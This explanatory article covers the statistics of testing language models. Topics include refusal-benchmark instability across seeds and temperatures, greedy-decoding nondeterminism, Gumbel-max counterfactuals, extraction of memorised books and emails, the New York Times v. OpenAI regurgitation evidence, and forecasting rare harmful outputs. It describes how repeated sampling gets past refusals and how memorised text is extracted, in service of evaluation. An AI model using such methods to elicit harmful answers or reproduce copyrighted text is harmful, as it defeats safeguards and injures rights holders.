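Refusal benchmarks send a model harmful requests and usually grade one reply to each. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) repeated every request to find out how often a different reply would have changed the grade.

The study used four fairly small models whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent them with no system prompt and no added text meant to defeat refusals. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku graded all 70,080 replies as refusals,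 partial compliance or compliance.

A larger Llama model also graded the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and it agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of them. Most disagreements were over what counts as a refusal. Of the 30,453 replies that the Llama grader labeled refusals, Haiku labeled 1,580 partial compliance and 940 full compliance. No human graded a sample to check which grader was right.

Larsen defines a request's stability index as the share of its 20 replies that received the most common grade. If a model complies partly in 11 replies, complies fully in 7 and refuses in 2, the index is 11/20, or 0.55. A request is unstable if its index is below 0.8, so that fewer than 16 replies agree. By Haiku's grades, the unstable share ranged from 6.7% of requests for Gemma to 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. Larsen concedes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Raising it to 0.9 increases the unstable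 share for Llama 3.1 8B from 10.4% to 17.6%. The index doesn't measure safety, because a model that always complies scores 1.

The study's main figure is the flip rate, the share of requests whose 20 replies did not all receive the same grade. It ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. The flip rate depends on how many replies the tester collects. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and otherwise complies, both grades appear in 64% of 20-reply tests but in only 23% of five-reply tests. Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 27.3% over all 20 replies and 5.1% over the five at temperature zero, and part of that gap comes from the smaller number of replies. It is fairer to compare the 5.1% with the 23.6% over five replies at temperature 1, which shows that temperature affects the flip rate.

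Measured stability also depends on which requests are tested. The mean index was 0.568 for requests for copyrighted text and 0.990 for requests about self-harm, so a benchmark with fewer copyright requests would probably make the same models look steadier.

### What a reliable single test means

Larsen reports that a single test of Llama 3.1 8B is 98.7% reliable at temperature zero and 92.5% reliable across temperatures. These are the rates at which one reply receives the same grade as the majority of replies to the same request, with five replies per request at temperature zero and 20 across temperatures. Both figures use the Llama grader's verdicts, and neither covers the other three models.

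The 92.5% reliability figure is the average stability index for this model and grader, because a request's index is the probability that a reply picked at random matches the majority of its replies. If 16 of a request's 20 replies are refusals, its index is 16/20.

A test can be reliable in this sense and still miss a serious failure. Suppose the model refuses a request in 13 of 20 replies and complies in 7. The majority grade is refusal, so a single test that finds a refusal counts as correct, even though the model complies 35% of the time. The 98.7% figure also applies only to greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the figure is 90.3%.

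Five seeds per temperature are too few to measure such rates for a single request. By the formula for a count of zero, five refusals in five replies exclude only compliance rates above 45%. Using only five replies also makes agreement with the majority look too high, because each reply is compared with a majority that it helped determine. If a model refuses exactly half the time, it has no majority behaviour, but a reply still matches the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time on average.

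Larsen also estimates how easily a persistent user could get a harmful answer. Only 454 of the 3,504 pairs of a request and a model (13%) had at least one compliant reply. Among these, the median expected number of attempts needed to get one is two. Two expected attempts correspond to a compliance rate of 50%, so in at least half of these pairs the model complies at least half the time. The median is therefore a poor guide to requests that a model usually refuses.

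All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave similarly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters, with ten seeds at each temperature. When the models were given requests they had refused under greedy decoding, 91.9% of their replies at the unusually high temperature of 2 were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests got at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten replies. This extends the finding to somewhat larger models, but not to the largest commercial ones. Some of the test requests were harmless, so a non-refusal was not always a safety failure.

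### Different text at temperature zero

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) makes no random choices, so changing the seed should not change the reply. Yet Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave character-for-character identical replies across all five seeds for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%. Most of the differences didn't affect the grade, since only 5.1% of requests received mixed grades for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen 2.5.

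The grader, Haiku, caused some of those mixed grades. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could grade the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and Haiku gave mixed grades on nine of them, so grading noise caused at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at temperature zero. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the other requests, grading noise alone could produce about 50 flips. But when the replies differ, the study's data can't show whether the replies or the grader caused a flip.

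The text itself varies because of rounding. Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

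According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, the order in which a graphics chip's parallel cores finish is not what makes a language model's replies vary, although engineers often assume that the chip adds numbers in that order. Multiplying the same two large matrices on such a chip a thousand times gave exactly the same result every time.

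Thinking Machines traces the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the software divides up the sums. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their partial results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests, but a user has no control over what other people send.

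A rounding difference affects greedy decoding only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Once a different token is chosen, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the reply can change completely. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

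The company then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical, which was strong evidence for its explanation. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26. Fixing the batch size alone may not reproduce results elsewhere, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change greedy outputs.

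"Temperature zero" therefore does not fully describe the stated conditions. When server load varies, a greedy system's elicitation probability can lie strictly between zero and one, and a test on a quiet server may not reproduce the mix of loads that users encounter. The 8 in 1,000 was a frequency across the batches in that experiment, not the probability that the model assigned to "New York City".

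### What a fixed seed achieves

If the arithmetic is reproducible, fixing the seed makes a run repeatable even above temperature zero, so another tester can obtain the same transcript and check the grading.

Repeating the run with the same seed returns the same reply every time, so it does not show how often the model refuses. Users' conversations use many different random numbers, so an estimate of how often users get refusals has to average over seeds.

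Restarting from the same random seed for every request can make a model's replies across a benchmark depend on one another. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 requests with probability 0.7, and the first random number determines whether it refuses, by the same rule for each request. The model then refuses either all 100 or none. The standard error of the observed refusal rate is 46 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points if the replies were independent. Real requests differ more than those in this example. A tester can avoid the problem by giving each request its own seed.

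Sharing random numbers is useful for comparing two models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran different models with the same random numbers on each question. This leaves each model's success rate unchanged but can make the difference between their scores less variable, because neither model gets luckier numbers than the other. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples than independent sampling to reach the same conclusions.

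The same arithmetic applies to one model under two prompts. Suppose its refusal rate is 70% under system prompt A and 50% under system prompt B. If the replies are independent, the variance of the difference within a pair is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.46. If the model, run with shared random numbers, refuses under A whenever it refuses under B, the difference equals 1 for 20% of pairs and 0 for the rest. The variance is then 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so the tester needs about 65% fewer pairs for the same precision.

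### A new reply and the same run under another prompt

Suppose the model has refused a request under prompt A, and its developer is considering prompt B. The developer might want to know how likely the model would be to refuse if someone sent the request again under B. They can find out by drawing new samples under B, and once they know that rate, the earlier refusal is irrelevant.

An investigator studying a particular conversation might instead ask whether that same run would have ended in a refusal if the prompt had been B, with all the random noise unchanged. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the two questions using a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A fresh sample under B shows the effect of an intervention, while the investigator's question is about a counterfactual in Pearl's narrower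 sense, because it concerns an outcome that has already occurred.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model outputting that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and resample the rest with new random noise, the next sentence may thank the user for asking. If we keep the original noise, the output may follow the same pattern and describe purple as the colour of lavender.

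Restarting from the original seed after the changed word would not have this effect. The program would use the random numbers for the reply's first token on the first token after "purple", and every later token would also get the wrong noise. Chatzi and colleagues solve this by storing the random number generator's state at every step, so that each position receives the same noise as before.

They also have to specify how noise and probabilities combine to select a token. They use the Gumbel-max method, which works as follows:

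1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. For each token, draw a number u at random between 0 and 1 and compute the noise value −log(−log u). Values produced in this way follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
3. Add each token's noise to its log probability, and pick the token with the largest total.

This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. To find out what the run would have produced under another prompt, we keep the same noise, substitute the new probabilities and again pick the largest total. We repeat this for each later token, using the text generated so far.

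In a simplified example, the choice between refusing and complying is a single token, and the noise is 0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for complying. Under A, the totals are log 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.16 for refusing and log 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.70 for complying, so the model refuses. Under B, both log probabilities are −0.69. With the same noise, the totals are −0.49 for refusing and −0.19 for complying, so the model complies. Because the noise is known, the counterfactual has a definite answer.

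Even if nobody recorded the noise, the refusal provides some information about it. Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values consistent with the observed text and run the model with them. In the refusal example, we can calculate the result directly. The model refuses under A when the noise for complying exceeds the noise for refusing by less than log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which happens in 70% of runs. It refuses under B when the difference is below zero, which happens in 50% of runs. Any noise values that produce a refusal under B therefore also produce one under A, so a run that refused under A would have refused under B with probability 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

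### Three answers with the same refusal rates

The 0.71 depends on the Gumbel-max method as well as on the two refusal rates. A simpler program could draw one number U between 0 and 1, then refuse under A if U is below 0.7 and under B if U is below 0.5. A run that refused under A would then have a 0.5/0.7 chance of refusing under B, which is again 0.71. But the program could instead refuse under B if U is above 0.5, which also happens half the time. A run that refused under A would then refuse under B only if U was between 0.5 and 0.7, a chance of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If the program draws a new U for B, the chance is 0.5.

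| How the noise is related | Refuses under both | Only under A | Only under B | Under neither | Chance of refusal under B, given refusal under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Same noise, Gumbel-max | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0.71 |
| Same noise, rule reversed under B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0.29 |

In every row the model refuses 70% of the time under A and 50% under B. An ordinary test runs each reply under only one prompt, so it can estimate those totals but not how results under A pair with results under B. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out more generally, in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, that different mechanisms can produce identical rates but different counterfactuals, and that no amount of such data can distinguish them.

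Oberst and Sontag also give an example that may look less contrived than the reversed rule, because the program uses the same kind of rule before and after the change. Call the four possible outcomes W, X, Y and Z. They have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% before the change, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% after it. The program lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where U falls. Suppose it picked X before the change, so U is between 0.25 and 0.5. With the order W, X, Y, Z, it would have picked Y after the change. With the order W, X, Z, Y, it would have picked Z, although the outcomes have the same probabilities in either order.

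It is odd that the change turns X into Y, because X is as probable as before and Y is less probable. The Gumbel-max method rules this out because it has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, which means that another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to the observed one's. In this example, the method gives a 77% chance that the outcome would still have been X and a 23% chance that it would have been Z. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that appeared, here from 25% to 77%.

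Stability is an assumption about the mechanism, and the observed rates cannot confirm it. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel mainly by its established use in decision-making research. Chatzi and colleagues compared it with a sampler that lays tokens along a line. With both samplers, texts generated with the original noise were closer to the original text than fresh samples were, and Gumbel-max kept them closer than the other sampler did. The choice of mechanism therefore measurably affects results for real models as well as in constructed examples.

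A tester who controls the software can read the sampler's code to see how it uses the noise, rather than choosing the most plausible assumption. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a Gumbel-max sampler. If the tester also has the generator's recorded states and reproducible arithmetic, they can run the same noise under B and see what the output would have been. A doctor can't run this kind of test to find out whether a patient would have survived without a drug.

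Even without the code or the noise, the two refusal rates limit how many runs could refuse under both prompts. With rates of 70% under A and 50% under B, at least 20% of runs must refuse under both (0.7 + 0.5 − 1), and at most 50% can. Dividing these limits by 0.7 shows that a run refused under A had between a 0.29 and 0.71 chance of also being refused under B. The range is narrower when both rates are close to one. With rates of 98% and 96%, it is 0.96 to 0.98. At 70% and 50%, outside testers of a closed service could not tell whether a refusal they saw under A would probably also have occurred under B, even if they collected a million replies under each prompt.

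## Memorised text and the New York Times case against OpenAI

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Researchers call this extraction and treat it as evidence that the model has memorised the passage, meaning its parameters encode the text in some form. Extraction can expose private information, such as phone numbers, and reproduce copyrighted novels and newspaper articles. Extraction is easier to grade than a refusal because a program can compare the output with the original. Whether a model would reproduce a given article depends on the prompt, the decoding settings and the number of attempts, all of which matter in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI.

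### Passages that greedy decoding misses

Developers usually test for memorisation with one attempt per passage. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, give the model the prefix and decode greedily. The passage counts as extractable if the output matches the suffix exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that users of real products mostly get sampled outputs and can try more than once, so the result of a single greedy attempt can differ from what they would get.

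On their measure, a passage is (n, p)-extractable if n independent attempts with the same prefix have a probability of at least p of producing the suffix at least once. If q is the prefix's elicitation probability, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^n, as before. It reaches p when

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Their main example comes from Pythia 12B, an open-weight research model with 12 billion parameters. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, greedy decoding reproduces the next 36 correctly. At the 37th, the model ranks the correct token second, so greedy decoding picks a different one and the rest of the output diverges from the original. Top-k sampling (k = 40, temperature 1) sometimes picks the correct token there, and the model then ranks every remaining token of the passage first. Sampling this way reproduces the whole rest of the passage 16.2% of the time.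 Greedy decoding would fail on every attempt, but four sampled attempts give a slightly better than even chance of obtaining the passage, and 17 give a 95% chance.

Greedy decoding can miss a likely text because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 50% and "a" a probability of 40%. After "the", no continuation has more than a 5% chance, but after "a", the rest of a memorised sentence has a 90% chance. Greedy decoding starts with "the" and misses the memorised sentence, even though that sentence has an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, and no sentence that begins with "the" exceeds 2.5%.

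Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate q without sampling, by running the full passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculation. Because the calculation has no sampling error, it can detect probabilities so small that counting would take thousands of outputs to reveal them.

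The team then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter model. With top-k sampling and no limit on attempts, the maximum rates were 9.04% and 16.07%. The choice of test also changed which of two similar models looked safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had much the same training data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of attempts.

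Greedy decoding can exaggerate the risk as well. If the correct token is the model's first choice at all 50 positions, with 90% probability each time, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, but a sampled output does so only 0.9^50, or 0.5%, of the time. Hayes and colleagues found that a user of the 2.8-billion-parameter model needs more than 17 attempts per passage before the share of passages with a 50% chance of extraction approaches the greedy rate. For a 99.9% chance, the user needs more than 169 attempts.

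With so many attempts, a model might by chance produce a text that it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a different collection, which was not in the training data. Within 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages.

### Whole books and near copies

Average rates over random passages are of limited use in a copyright case, because courts ask whether someone copied a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training.

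Their program moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each step it takes 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as the prefix and calculates the probability that the model will continue with the next 50, the suffix. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping tests. A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, an average of about 87% per token. The team chose this threshold to exclude text that a model might produce without having memorised it, not to measure practical risk. At exactly 0.1%, a user would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of getting the suffix.

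Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The large exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Most of the tests require the user to have 50 tokens of the true text for every 50 they extract, so they do not by themselves show that someone without the book could get it from the model. For *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues started from only the first few words of the first chapter and used a deterministic procedure to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

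Exact matching is a strict standard, since an output that changes one comma would fail it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B reproduces one suffix exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Two continuations that differ from it only slightly have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, and the more likely of these is the greedy output. If near copies count, the chance of success on each attempt is therefore at least 35.8%, and a user needs two attempts instead of five for at least an even chance of success.

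Adding up all the near copies is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two positions. Sampling is expensive too, since a reliable estimate of a 0.1% chance takes about 100,000 outputs per passage. The 2026 paper describes a cheaper method:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows.
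2. Keep the most probable partial texts, typically 20, and discard the rest.
3. Extend each of these in the same way, and repeat until the texts reach the length of the suffix.
4. Add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the original.

The total is a lower bound, because the search may have discarded other near copies. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 outputs. Counting near copies as well as exact ones raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages in the experiments, it raised the chance of extraction from zero to more than 85%.

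These methods require the model's token probabilities, and the studies used models that continue a text, not chatbots that can refuse a request. Outsiders who want to know whether ChatGPT would reproduce a text usually have to send it prompts and count how often the text appears in its answers.

### Exhibit J and the attempts behind it

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. Exhibit J to the complaint contains examples of outputs that reproduce Times articles, which the parties call regurgitation. In a February 2024 motion to dismiss, OpenAI (2024) replied that it had taken the Times "tens of thousands of attempts" to generate them. On its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company still accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force regurgitation and says that people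 do not use ChatGPT this way.

The two sides could both be right, because the exchange mixes up three claims:

- The model can produce the text.
- A user who tried n times would probably obtain it.
- Ordinary use often yields it.

If a model can produce an article from memory, this supports the argument that the model itself contains a copy, one of the issues Cooper and colleagues identify in the current lawsuits. How often ordinary users receive the text is more relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces the newspaper in the market. Courts weigh that effect when they decide whether copying was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

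A few selected outputs are enough to show that the model can produce the text, even if the tester failed tens of thousands of times first, because a long exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. When Hayes and colleagues tested emails from outside the training data, practically none had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. Undisclosed prompts would be a more serious problem than the failed attempts. If a prompt contained the passage, or if the product had just fetched the article from the web, the model could have copied the text without having memorised it.

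The claim about a user who tries n times needs an estimate of q, the chance that one attempt succeeds. A reader who sees only a successful output cannot estimate q without knowing how many attempts the tester made. If the tester obtained an article on the only attempt, the Wilson interval for q runs from 21% to 100%. If she obtained it once in 20,000 attempts with the same prompt, the interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.03%, and at the observed rate a user would need almost 14,000 attempts for a 50% chance of obtaining the article.

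OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands of attempts doesn't settle the matter either, because a total doesn't show how the tester divided them. Suppose she makes 20,000 attempts and collects 100 articles. She may have tried each of those articles 200 times and succeeded once with each. In that case q is about 0.5%, and a user who wants a particular article needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of getting it. Or she may have tried 20,000 articles once each, in which case the model could reproduce those 100 almost every time and most of the others never. She could find out by sending the successful prompts again and counting how many of the new outputs reproduce the articles.

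The claim also needs to describe the user. Someone trying to avoid a paywall may know an article's headline and opening sentences, so a test that supplies only those is realistic. A prompt that quotes half the article is unrealistic, because anyone who could write it would already have much of the text.

OpenAI may have been able to look up the number of attempts. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the Times and four other groups of publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), say that OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the interface for programmers, for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the complaint. Logs that contained the tester's successes would normally contain the failures too. In the same motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying virtually all of its API logs.

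### Tests with a known number of attempts

Experts for both sides have since run tests and counted the attempts. The table shows the results as reported in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4, in which OpenAI asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. All the figures therefore come from OpenAI, including those for the tests by the plaintiffs' experts.

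| Who ran the test | Works tested | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, with prompts about the works | 710, chosen at random | More than 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, with "adversarial" prompts | 19, one from each news outlet | More than 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of a work's content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Works asserted by these plaintiffs | More than 250 million prompts | Part of the text for under 2.6% of works; on average, under 4.4% of each of those works |

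Finding no regurgitation in 68,000 outputs is weaker evidence that it is rare than the number of outputs suggests, because the expert sent an average of 96 prompts about each work, and results probably vary most from work to work. If the outputs were independent, the result would exclude rates above about 1 in 23,000. Counting works instead, zero successes in 710 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.42% on the share of works that would yield text under this test. The trade publication PPC Land reports, from the same brief, that the plaintiffs assert more than 10.8 million works, so the result is compatible with the same prompts extracting text from up to about 45,000 of them.

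Some of the 710 works may also have had no chance of appearing in the outputs. According to PPC Land, OpenAI argues that the plaintiffs' own experts found only 6.3 million of the asserted works in its training data. If the others were absent, the models would never have been trained on about 300 of 710 randomly chosen works. OpenAI cannot easily use these works as evidence both that it did not copy them and that its models do not memorise their training data.

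The adversarial test is closer to what a determined user would do, but 19 works are too few to reveal rare exceptions. If 1 article in 100 were as thoroughly memorised as *Harry Potter* is in Llama 3.1 70B, a random sample of 19 would contain none of them 83% of the time. The average of 2.3% also hides differences between works, which would matter to a publisher whose article was the exception. The model could have reproduced 2.3% of every article, or 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18.

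The plaintiffs' tests, which OpenAI describes as extreme, used 250 million prompts in total. That is more than any user would send, but the prompts were spread over a very large collection of works. If the experts divided them evenly among ten million works, each work received only 25. If all 25 failed, q for that work could still be as high as 11%. The brief does not give the actual division, so we can't tell whether the experts made many attempts on a few works or a few attempts on many. Many attempts on a few works would be much better evidence about what a persistent user could obtain.

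The result of under 2.6% is also a share of works, not the chance that an attempt succeeds. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of those is about 157,000. The tests support the claim that the models can produce parts of the articles that yielded text. They are weaker evidence about what ChatGPT produces for its users because, according to OpenAI, the experts used non-public models and special settings available only through the API. A filter or a trained refusal could make q much lower in the consumer product.

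OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs' experts extracted from Google's snippets in the Google Books lawsuit, where the court still found fair use. The comparison concerns how much of a work an expert could obtain with great effort, and it does not give n or q for a reader who wants one article.

### Counting regurgitation in the chat logs

Only conversations with real users can show what a model outputs in ordinary use. The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI asked her to reconsider, writing that it knew of no court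 that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

OpenAI had offered to run a search itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang rejected this proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. Her decision also made the evidence easier to evaluate. If OpenAI had run the search, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on its software's selection and could not have checked what it missed. With the full sample, both sides can run their own searches and calculate rates using the same total number of conversations.

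OpenAI reports that its expert found 24 verbatim regurgitations in the 20 million conversations, or about 1 in 830,000 (0.00012%). The Wilson interval runs from roughly 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 560,000, so chance variation in the sample matters little. OpenAI also says that the plaintiffs' experts calculated rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011% for the different publishers, and that the longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words.

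The lowest of these rates, for The Intercept, is 1 in 50 million. It cannot come from the 20 million conversations alone, because a single case among them would be a rate of 1 in 20 million. In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that OpenAI's brief counts 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, the sum of the two sets. If the 88 million logs did come from before the filter, it is harder to attribute the low total to the filter.

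On these counts, ordinary conversations very rarely contain a verbatim copy of the plaintiffs' articles. But the rate is an average over everything that people ask ChatGPT, including recipes and computer code, so nobody can infer from it how often a user who asks for an article gets it. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 included a request for the text of one of these articles, the sample would contain 200 such requests, and 24 regurgitations would mean that 12% of them succeeded.

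A low rate can also produce many copies. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation and the rate of 24 in 20 million still applied, about 1,200 conversations a week would contain a regurgitation. Most would probably be short, given the lengths that the experts found. A search for exact matches also misses near copies, which can add considerably to the total, as the results for OLMo 2 show.

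### The dispute over the sample

The News Plaintiffs argue that the sample of 20 million conversations does not represent the conversations it came from, and they want the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on it. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it to preserve them in May 2025. They also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly because of these deletions and partly because of a processing error.

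OpenAI's expert reported a regurgitation rate of 1.2 per million conversations for the whole sample. If the 90% of conversations that OpenAI did not replace have that rate, the missing 10% would need a rate of (2.4 − 0.9 × 1.2)/0.1, or 13.2 per million, to double the overall rate to 2.4 per million. That is 11 times the rate in the rest. The missing conversations could differ this much if they were of a special kind, but even then only about 1 conversation in 400,000 would contain regurgitation. The deletion of billions of logs is harder to assess, because it could have changed the whole collection from which the sample came.

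The plaintiffs argue that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. In these conversations, the model can copy passages from a fetched article without having memorised them. A shortage of such conversations could make the rate of copying in ordinary use look too low, but it would not affect an estimate of how often the model reproduces articles from memory alone.

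Redactions could also have hidden some matches, because a search for identical strings of words can miss a passage if a name in the middle of it is blacked out. The first version of the data that OpenAI delivered, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. The search results therefore depend on which version an expert used.

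A second sample might have resolved some of these doubts. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI already had a separate set of 78 million de-identified conversations and tools to search it while it was telling the court that searching its logs would require a new system. OpenAI answered that the 78 million came from the same body of conversations that the 20 million represent. If so, a count in the larger set should give a similar rate, and a large difference would be a reason to distrust one of the samples.

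The plaintiffs' sanctions motion asks the court to exclude the sample, to find that the logs contain, or would have contained if OpenAI had produced them properly, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, and to instruct the jury accordingly. Because such a finding would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, it could not be used to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

The motion has already affected the main case. PPC Land reports that when the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment on September 4, they pressed their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, because they consider the issue premature for OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions. The judge had not decided the requests for summary judgment by November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

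## Forecasting rare harmful answers from a small test

Suppose one query in 1,000 has a 10% chance of getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, and the other 999 have no chance. A developer who tests 100 random queries, with one output each, has about a 1% chance of seeing the instructions. If users send 10,000 queries of the same kind, the chance that at least one query gets the instructions is 63%.

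Sampling each test query many times would help only a little, because there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 queries is dangerous. The zero-occurrence bound doesn't help either, since seeing no harmful answers in 100 outputs rules out only rates above 3%, and the true rate here is 0.01%.

Real queries rarely divide so cleanly into dangerous and safe. If the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester can extrapolate from that rise to larger sets of queries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a method for this in February 2025.

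### Three measures of risk

The method forecasts three quantities for n queries in use:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The aggregate risk is, as before, the chance of at least one occurrence, here with one output per query.

In the opening example, with 10,000 queries, the worst-query risk is almost certainly 10%, the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 5% is 0.1%, and the aggregate risk is 63%. If every query had an elicitation probability of 0.1% instead, the worst-query risk would fall to 0.1% and no query would exceed the 5% threshold, but the aggregate risk would rise to more than 99.99%. The developer could remove the danger in the first case by finding and blocking one query in 1,000, but would have no particular query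 to block in the second.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. Scores can be any real number, and converting a score ψ back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) always gives a number between zero and one, so extrapolating scores cannot produce a forecast above 100%.

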